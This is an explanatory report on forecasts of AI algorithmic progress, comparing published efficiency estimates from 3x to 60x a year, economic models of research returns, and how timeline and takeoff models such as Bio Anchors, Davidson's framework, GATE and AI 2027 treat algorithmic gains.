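# Forecasts of Future Algorithmic Progress in AI

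## What does a forecast of algorithmic progress predict, and from what starting rate?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to turn computing power into capable AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text and performs tasks well. Training compute is the total arithmetic in that computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen several-fold every year since the early 2010s, as researchers found better model designs, training procedures and data. Forecasters want to know whether it will keep falling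 at that rate, but they first have to establish what the rate has been, and the main estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year.

### What the forecast states

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If reaching a certain exam score takes 10²⁴ FLOP one year and a quarter of that the next, efficiency has grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 in some reference year. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute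 of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the older methods would have needed that much compute to reach the same capability.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of general text. Post-training then adapts it for particular uses, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to favor whatever led to correct answers.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, compares OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. From the way MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's older models, one can work out how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match the newer model's score.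 Spread over the years between the releases, the gain in efficiency is 2x to 5x a year.

A forecast of algorithmic progress extends a rate of efficiency improvement into the future. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / gᵗ FLOP after t years. The required compute halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

To predict the capability of future models, a forecaster must also account for growth in training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies hardware improvement of about 1.5x a year, investment growth of about 2.5x and algorithmic gains to get growth in effective compute of about 10x a year, a figure the paper calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at 5x a year for the largest models and algorithmic efficiency gains at 2x to 6x, which together would mean 10x to 30x a year.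 These combined rates are easy to confuse with rates for algorithms alone, some of which are also 10x.

It can also be unclear whether a forecast is about catch-up progress or progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure it. Progress at the frontier is the extra capability that better methods give the best model of the day. Measuring it requires estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to build this year's best model. Nobody tests this at full scale, so researchers infer the answer from statistical laws that relate compute to performance.

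### The main estimates

The figure of 3x a year, the one that forecasters have used most, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on three standard collections of text, where the score reflects how well a model predicts the next token. Their starting point was an established scaling law for the prediction error L:

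L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication even when the real quantities stay fixed. They fitted the equation to the models and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, which most later authors round up to 3x. After updates to the data, the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

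The rate implies a total gain of about 22,000x when extrapolated over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues note that no two models in their data show a saving close to that size, partly because nobody in 2014 used enormous amounts of compute on a language model.

In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. A 2020 paper from his team had suggested 1.68x a year, but he thought the pace had since risen, and he noted that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware. He did not show how he arrived at 4x.

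Text prediction is a narrow measure, and individual benchmarks become useless for comparisons over long periods once the best models score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. An AI system's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises or falls along an S-shaped curve whose steepness varies by benchmark. Educational testers use the same idea to compare students who sat different exams. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks to one another, so two systems with no test in common can still be compared.

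The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch AI now computes it from 41 benchmarks, and its *AI software progress* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 as of September 2026. A single score doesn't show differences between skills. In software engineering, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks above GPT-6 Astra.

To convert capability gains into efficiency gains, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that better methods shift the line upward. They estimated the line's slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their methods and data and differ mainly in scale. They then measured how far the line had shifted each year. They estimated that efficiency grew about 6x a year for the most capable models, and about 9x a year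 for the models with the best methods, whether or not those were the most capable. But these estimates depend heavily on the slope, which is based on only twelve models. The slope from the LLaMA 2 family gives 4x a year, while the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. If extra compute adds little capability, as in the LLaMA 3.1 family, they have to attribute more of the observed improvement to methods.

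In his 2026 essay, Ho reviewed these and other studies and gave a best guess of about 10x a year for the whole training process, with an 80% credible interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement rather than the result of any one fit. He considers the evidence poor and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

The highest of the prominent estimates is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score thresholds, he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope across thresholds was 16x a year, while an average weighted toward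 the thresholds he trusted most was nearly 60x. Overall, he expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### Why the numbers differ

Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate of 3x deliberately excludes post-training, and its data end in 2023, before the release of models that reason at length before answering. Ho's 10x is meant to include everything, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend to it. Ho cites only scattered evidence, including a gain of roughly 10x from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests and an informal estimate of 3x a year from Anthropic, given without supporting argument. The increase from 3x or 6x to 10x is therefore the least well supported part of his figure, though it is hard to dispute that including post-training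 raises the estimate.

Another part comes from which models are compared. A study of catch-up progress looks for the model that took the least compute to train at each level of capability. Developers of such models can train them on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation, while developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting ignores the compute that went into the stronger model, so the whole saving appears to be an efficiency gain. Scher deliberately counts distilled models because followers will distil. This seems right for estimating how soon others can reproduce a dangerous capability, but it inflates the rate when the aim is to predict what the best model will be able to do next year.

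At any given time, developers also differ greatly in how much compute they need for the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds gaps of up to 61x. This conflicts with the assumption in Ho and colleagues' first study that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Ho has since called the assumption clearly false, and reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

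The same gaps led a critic to object that Scher's steep slopes came from a few models whose developers had used extra compute to make up for weak methods, especially Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. If a line starts at such a model, the next competent developer to reach the same score will appear to have made a large algorithmic advance. The premise holds for Llama, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that DeepSeek-V3 surpassed Llama 3 with about ten times less compute. But when Scher removed both models, his weighted average fell only from almost 60x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the steep slopes.

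The method is fragile for other reasons too. At one threshold, the fitted rate is about 30,000x a year. Ho shows how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two points implies an improvement of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year. Recent models also tend to be better tuned to the popular benchmarks, and many use far more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. All of these factors push the estimate up. Extreme slopes barely affect the median of 16x, so it is a safer reading of Scher's data than the 60x in his title. Even the median is probably somewhat high as a measure of better training methods.

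*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms make it about 3x cheaper each year to run models at a given level of performance. This figure sometimes appears beside the training estimates as if it confirmed them. However, it concerns the cost of using a model once it exists, and its closeness to the training estimate is a coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the corresponding rate on a test of graduate-level science at 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

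### How much of the gain is better algorithms?

All these estimates attribute to "algorithms" any progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this label is wrong because most of the progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, whose design and training set-up he describes as practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its data. Developers replaced barely filtered web pages with synthetic text and expert-written problems aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge argues from experience and offers no measurements, but he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from.

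Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12.0x over the period, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7x. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in six years, which is less than the 44x that multiplying the two savings would give. Patel and Han warn that small models may gain more from careful data filtering than large ones do, and that much work on model design made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at this scale cannot measure.

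Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), interprets similar evidence differently. He studied a public competition to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible. With data and model size held constant, efficiency grew about 1.6x a year from GPT-2 in 2019. Letting the data change as well raises this to about 2.2x a year. But GPT-2's developers had made many passes over a small dataset, and Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from better data came from using data more effectively. He estimates that data quality alone contributed a gain of 2x to 4x over the whole period.

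Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and doubts that training methods are improving at a rapid exponential rate at all. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has no experience training language models. He grants that the Transformer, the design that took over language modelling around 2018, was a great advance. He estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since then add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He thinks the 3x estimate from Ho and colleagues is largely an artefact of scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with training compute, so that training bigger Transformers shows up as algorithmic progress.

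Byrnes argues that Amodei's 4x probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the traffic between them cuts this to 40%, and its engineers then restore the 60%. The company may well record an algorithmic gain of 1.5x. A forecaster who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts it twice, because the chip growth figure already treats the new chips as if they ran at 60%. Byrnes also doesn't find 4x a year credible over seven years, since it would compound to about 16,000x. Commenters replied that Amodei had given 4x only as the current rate, and that recent models from DeepSeek and others contain many techniques missing from the experiments Byrnes relied on. The first reply matches Amodei's text, but Byrnes answers that the sizes and frequencies of the individual improvements in the essay still imply at least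 3,000x over the period.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests the saving might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning method, 2.5x from software tuned to the chips and 8x from data. The split is guesswork, but if the hardware figure is about right, 100x remains for everything else, or 1.9x a year.

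Three separate analyses of small models give between 1.6x and 2.2x a year with data improvements included, clearly below 3x. They do not refute the higher estimates, because all three use scales where scale-dependent improvements contribute little, and none includes modern post-training. But they make it hard to believe that a steady stream of new algorithms alone produces anything close to 10x a year.

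Whether better data belongs in the total depends on what the forecast is for. A cleaner dataset reduces the compute needed for training, as a new optimiser does, so a forecast of training requirements should include it. To judge whether the trend can last, it helps to separate out data gains, because they depend on payments to experts, synthetic text and a finite stock of web pages. As Byrnes notes, better training data helps a model only slightly in predicting a fixed body of ordinary text, which was the measure in the 2024 study. It helps a great deal on benchmarks, which Scher and the ECI use. That may be one reason the later figures are higher.

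### Five years of compounding

Small differences in an annual rate compound quickly. The table gives each estimate as a halving time and as the total fall in required compute over five years at that rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Halving time | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.6 months | 243x |
| Amodei (2025) | Guess at the current rate | 4x | 6.0 months | 1,024x |
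| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining, most capable models | 6x | 4.6 months | 7,776x |
| Ho (2026) | All training | 10x | 3.6 months | 100,000x |
| Scher (2025), median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 3.0 months | about 1 million x |
| Scher (2025), weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 2.0 months | about 780 million x |

Even rounding the rate makes a noticeable difference over five years. The 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues reported gives a 141x gain, while the rounded rate of 3x per year gives 243x.

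The last row cannot be a serious five-year forecast, and Scher did not offer it as one. It implies that a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in five years, which is roughly seven seconds on one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, at the peak speed Gundlach lists. Catch-up rates from a two-year window describe how fast followers close a gap that someone else has opened, and they have to fall well before compute requirements reach that level.

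The choice between 3x and 10x is harder, since a careful forecaster could defend either. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, five years of progress at 3x a year would cut that to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP for the same capability, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At 10x a year it would need 10²¹ FLOP, about 400 times less. Governments face the same uncertainty when they write rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, points out that these thresholds must come down as efficiency rises, and that at some point dangerous models could be trainable on hardware too small to monitor. If a regulator plans for 3x and the actual rate is 10x, compute requirements will fall as far in less than two and a half years as the regulator expected in five.

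## Do better algorithms get harder to find?

Extending a rate of 3x or 10x a year assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as quickly as they do now. Whether they can depends on how much research they do, and on whether each new improvement takes more research than the last. Many models of AI progress combine the two in an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

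dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research input, which combines the labour of researchers and AI systems with the computing power they use for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams test the same idea. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the search gets as methods improve. If β is 0, a fixed amount of research raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

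Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how this growth rate itself changes:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research input. Growing research input speeds progress up, and the growing difficulty of the search slows it down. In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and the two terms on the right are equal. Rearranging gives the return to research:

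r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Growth rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so tripling every year is a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and growing 23% a year is a rate of ln 1.23, or 0.21.

### Evidence from other industries

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth with the effective number of researchers behind it in a range of industries, products and firms. Growth per researcher, which they call research productivity, was falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

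For the US economy as a whole, they used total factor productivity, which is the output produced from given amounts of labour and capital. Productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew 5.15% a year, so r was about 0.27. Their own method gives a similar value, 0.32.

The chip figure is less alarming than it sounds. An 18-fold increase over roughly four decades is about 7% a year. If density doubled every two years, it grew about 35% a year on the same logarithmic scale, so r was about 5. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from an economics think tank, makes a related objection. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, and it was not surprised that the next doubling would need 25 times as many researchers (its figure) as the first. It argues that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether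 ideas have become "harder" to find. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the standard is right for forecasts of AI progress because they extend an exponential.

A more serious problem is that the data may not show that researchers drive progress at all. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the US productivity figures by adding random variation to Jones's equation and estimating the parameters that made the actual history most likely. Its estimate of r, 0.25, was close to the earlier ones, but it could not rule out a λ of zero, at which the number of researchers has no effect (p = 0.13). Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely (correlation 0.97) that 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would.

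### Estimates for software and machine learning

Erdil and his co-authors had better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors test and record each change. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in compute, and measured research input by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Here they did find evidence that research input matters (p = 0.004), and they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

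The estimated r of 0.83 for Stockfish is far below the 2.4 that comes from dividing its efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% a year. Dividing growth rates is exact only in steady growth, which by their estimates Stockfish had not yet reached. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The difference matters for AI because many published values of r come from dividing growth rates.

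For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of four to 21 years. They measured research input by counting the authors publishing on each subject. To estimate r, they used Bayesian inference, starting with a very wide range of possible values, from about 0.03 to 38, and narrowing it with the field's one data point.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r (median) | 90% interval |
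|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are far above the value for the US economy, so extra research seems to yield more in software than in the economy as a whole. However, a single observation is not enough to tell whether Jones's equation describes these fields, and Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to how they counted researchers.

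Later estimates that focus on AI fall in a similar range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several of them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r at 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a range of 1 to 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

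### Which research counts?

Nobody knows exactly which research produces better algorithms for language models, so measures of research effort vary. A narrow measure counts only the staff and computing power of the leading laboratories, while a broad one counts everyone working in the field. In a young field, the narrow measure usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the narrow measure. They cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. Based on these estimates, they assume research input triples annually. They also assume efficiency triples annually, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the laboratories, Ho and Whitfill use staff growth of 2.3x a year and compute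 spending growth of 3.7x, and give compute about two thirds of the weight. Research input then grows about 3.2x a year, which puts r just below 1.

An appendix to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses a broad measure, the growth of research and engineering staff across the sector, which it puts at about 23% a year without giving a source. Dividing by this much smaller number raises r to about 5. The starting rate of algorithmic progress also matters, as the table shows.

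| Research input | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 3x a year | r if efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories, staff and compute | 3x | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Leading laboratories, staff only | 2.4x | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Research and engineering staff, whole sector | 1.23x | 5.3 | 11.1 |

The argument for counting the whole field is that laboratories build on published research, and some of their new staff were already working on AI at universities and other companies. Hiring them adds to the laboratory's headcount but not to the field's. However, much of the sector's staff never works on training large models, and few people outside the laboratories have the computing power to test an idea at scale. Counting only laboratory staff is probably more accurate for recent years, now that a handful of companies do so much of the relevant work. Even this narrow measure includes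 people in sales and administration.

The figures also cover different periods, since the 3x rate for efficiency is for 2012 to 2023, while the laboratory staff figures begin around 2022, just before the ChatGPT boom. If research input grew more slowly in the earlier years, as seems likely, r for that period was above 1.

A forecaster has to use the same measure of research input for future growth as for estimating r. If they applied the r of 5 estimated from sector-wide staff to laboratories that triple their input each year, they would predict progress of 3⁵, or 243x, a year.

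### Are the easy ideas running out?

Each improvement can be discovered only once, and AI researchers have already used up some large and fairly simple ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples from 2022: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data that had made developers use compute inefficiently. The usual reply is that people could have said the same at any time in the past decade, yet progress continued. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of progress as smooth and steady, and rely on this when they divide one growth rate by the other.

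The evidence that progress has been steady is weaker than it seems. The 2024 study behind the 3x figure fitted an equation in which efficiency grows at a constant rate, so its result can't be evidence that the rate was constant. Its uncertainty interval is also wide enough that the rate could have changed a lot over the period, and Amodei thought the pace had increased.

Progress can be steady even while improvements are getting harder to find. Suppose they were not getting harder to find (β = 0), λ were 1, and research input tripled every year. The growth rate of efficiency would then triple every year too, so progress of 3x in one year would be followed by 27x in the next and almost 20,000x in the year after that. With λ at 0.5, annual progress would still rise from 3x to 27x in two years. Progress has not sped up like this. If research input has been growing quickly and does drive progress,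 a steady rate means that improvements have been getting harder to find and that developers have made up for it by doing more research.

Growth rates alone cannot show how much research input matters to algorithmic progress. Algorithms might improve at their own pace or because of something else, such as larger training runs. When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, a regression can recover only the ratio of their growth rates. Progress may also increase research input, because investors put money into laboratories when AI is advancing quickly. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for their chess estimate and say it could have biased the result in either direction.

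The evidence is consistent with better algorithms gradually getting harder to find. It gives little support to the stronger claim that the good ideas are nearly gone. If they were, progress would slow even while research input kept growing at its old rate. Estimates of the rate of progress made since 2023 are, if anything, higher than older ones, although part of the increase comes from measuring different things.

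### What happens if research input slows?

If progress has depended on fast-growing research input, it will slow when that growth slows. In steady growth, g_A = r · g_R. So if r = 1 and growth in the laboratories' research input slows from 3x to 1.5x a year, algorithmic progress eventually slows from 3x to 1.5x a year too.

How fast the rate falls depends on λ and β separately. If both are 1, the annual rate is about 2x after one year and just under 1.6x after five. If both are 0.4, which is close to the values for Stockfish, it is still 2.4x after one year and about 1.8x after five. The total five-year efficiency gain is about 19x in the first case and 40x in the second, compared with 243x if research input had kept tripling. Past data on AI provide almost no evidence about which case is closer to the truth, so a forecaster who is confident that r is 1 should still be unsure how soon a slowdown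 would become visible.

Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on the growth of compute, but they do not say when these would take effect. The number of researchers also seems unlikely to keep growing at anything like 3x a year for more than two or three more years. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 135,000 after three years and 1.2 million after five. Even doubling every year would bring it to 160,000 after five years. The people hired last may also contribute less than those hired first.

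Computing power can grow for longer, because chips keep getting cheaper. If hardware improves 1.5x a year, growing compute by 3.3x a year requires spending to grow 2.2x a year. At that rate, a research budget of $10 billion would reach about $107 billion in three years and $515 billion in five. A very successful company could conceivably spend $107 billion, but $515 billion would strain even the largest. How far extra compute can make up for a shortage of researchers is disputed.

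The broad measure gives much less cause for concern. Growth of 23% a year means 2.8 times as many researchers and engineers after five years, which universities and employers could plausibly supply. A forecaster who accepts this measure can extend the 3x rate into the 2030s without assuming anything unusual, while one who accepts the narrow measure has to expect a slowdown around the end of this decade, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to replace the missing growth in staff. That shift has begun. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

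## What do timeline and takeoff models assume?

A forecaster who expects hiring at AI laboratories to slow has to decide how much of the research AI systems will take over. Published models of AI progress differ widely in how they account for this, and the oldest leave it out. Some are timeline models, which predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, and others are takeoff models, which predict how fast AI will improve once it is very capable.

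Almost all timeline and takeoff models follow the same procedure. The modeller estimates how much effective compute a capability would take, projects training compute and algorithmic efficiency forward, multiplies the two, and finds the year when the product passes the requirement. Algorithmic progress is therefore a single multiplier on compute. None of the models has a separate term for better training data or distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that help only in very large training runs.

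### A fixed rate

In her influential 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve this requirement about every 2.5 years until the total saving reached a maximum, regardless of how many people did research or whether AI helped them.

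A halving time of 2.5 years, equivalent to progress of 1.3x a year, was a deliberately cautious choice. A rate of 3x a year later became standard. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to 16x and the second to 59,000x. The report's median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) also has a fixed rate, but draws it at random from a range in each simulation. The starting point is a measured rate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x. Progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower than in computer vision, so Epoch AI multiplies the rate by a correction from a poll of its own staff. The median correction is about 0.66, which brings progress down to 1.8x a year. (The model's written specification has 0.55 orders of magnitude in place of 0.4, apparently left over from an earlier staff poll, and that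 would give 2.3x.)

The same kind of poll supplied the maximum total gain, with a median of about 160,000x. If G is the gain without any limit and M is the maximum, the model's gain is

A = M · (1 − e^(−G/M))

The limit reduces the gain by only 5% when G is a tenth of M, and by 37% when G equals M. At 1.8x a year, G would take about 20 years to reach M, so in most simulations the limit has little effect before the 2040s.

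### Progress that depends on research

Tom Davidson replaced the fixed schedule with the research equation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long it will take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that training the 20% AI would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods and training the 100% AI would take 10³⁶, so developers would have to raise effective compute 10,000-fold to get from one to the other.

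If λ is 1 in the research equation, efficiency is a power of all the research done so far, and each doubling of that total doubles efficiency r times. Davidson put r at 1.25, which he calculated from the past rate of progress and the past growth rate of research spending. He called his spending estimate shaky. For progress, he used the cautious 2.5-year doubling time from Bio Anchors, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. With a doubling time of 15 months, the same spending data would have given an r of 2.5. A low starting rate makes the forecast more cautious both directly and by lowering the estimated return to research.

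In these models, AI does a growing share of research tasks. If AI does a share x of them, people can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise output by a factor of up to 1/(1−x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64. The exponent of 3 reflects his guess about how much the remaining human tasks would limit output. A shortage of computing power for experiments can slow research further.

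The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses functions of the same form for hardware research and for the production of goods and services. In the model, AI therefore also improves chips and grows the economy, which pays for bigger training runs.

These feedbacks affect the results far more than the slow start does. In the median simulation results, efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is a decade away, every 2.4 years when it is five years away, and about every ten weeks in the final year. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes 5 years with automation, compared with about 12 without it. He used the same range of training requirements as Bio Anchors, yet his median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the comparable Bio Anchors date.

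Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment. It uses the same research equation, but with money as the research input. Efficiency growth starts in 2025 at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year, so efficiency doubles annually. Epoch AI took a return of 1.25 for research labour from Erdil and colleagues' studies of software and machine learning. It multiplied this return by 0.35 because it assumed that extra money buys proportionally less extra research, so r is only about 0.44 for each doubling of spending. To keep efficiency doubling every year in the long run, the planner would have to raise research spending about 5x a year.

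*GATE* has no separate term for AI systems that do AI research. When AI automates more of the economy, output grows and the planner can spend more on research, whether people or AI systems do it. That suits a model of the world economy but leaves out the most direct feedback, in which a laboratory uses its newest AI model to design the next one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, could not tell how the model handled AI systems becoming better at research as developers trained them with more compute.

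He was also unsure how returns fall as efficiency nears its limit. The published paper's formula multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the cap that remains on a logarithmic scale. The default cap is 10,000x in the paper's parameter table and 100,000x in its text. With a 10,000x cap, the growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has risen 100x, before counting any increase in the difficulty of research. A cap of a given size therefore affects growth much sooner in *GATE* than in the Direct Approach model.

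### Guessing the speed-up directly

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, depicts AI automating AI research within a year or so. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (2025) provided the numbers for that part in *Takeoff Forecast*. They based their forecast on a series of milestones rather than a projection of efficiency. The first milestone is a "superhuman coder" that does the coding work of the best human engineer faster and more cheaply. For each step, they estimated how many years people would need without AI help or extra training compute, and how much AI would speed them up.

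For example, they thought people alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. AI would multiply the speed of research by 25 at the start of this step and by 250 at the end, so the step would take about four months. Over the whole sequence, the multiplier rises from 5 for the superhuman coder to 2,000 for superintelligence, and the median time from the first to the second is about a year.

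The 19 years include an allowance for research getting harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that an AI as good as a median researcher would arrive after ten years' worth of human research, and one as good as the best researcher after 15, a 1.5-fold increase in total research. They defined the next step as twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies total research by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. Their 80% interval for that difference runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

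In this example, the value of the AI's research labour rises fivefold while total research grows by half, so r is about 4. If the step had taken ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3. These values are not comparable with Davidson's 1.25, because they measure doublings in the value of research labour and his measures doublings of efficiency.

The speed-ups are educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the 25x, which gave 417x, 26x and 24x. They set aside the 417x because it felt too high. The 26x starts from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading laboratories, then applied further guesses about the value of more and better researchers. The agreement between 26x and 24x adds little support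 for the estimate, because both include the same 2.5x adjustment for researcher quality.

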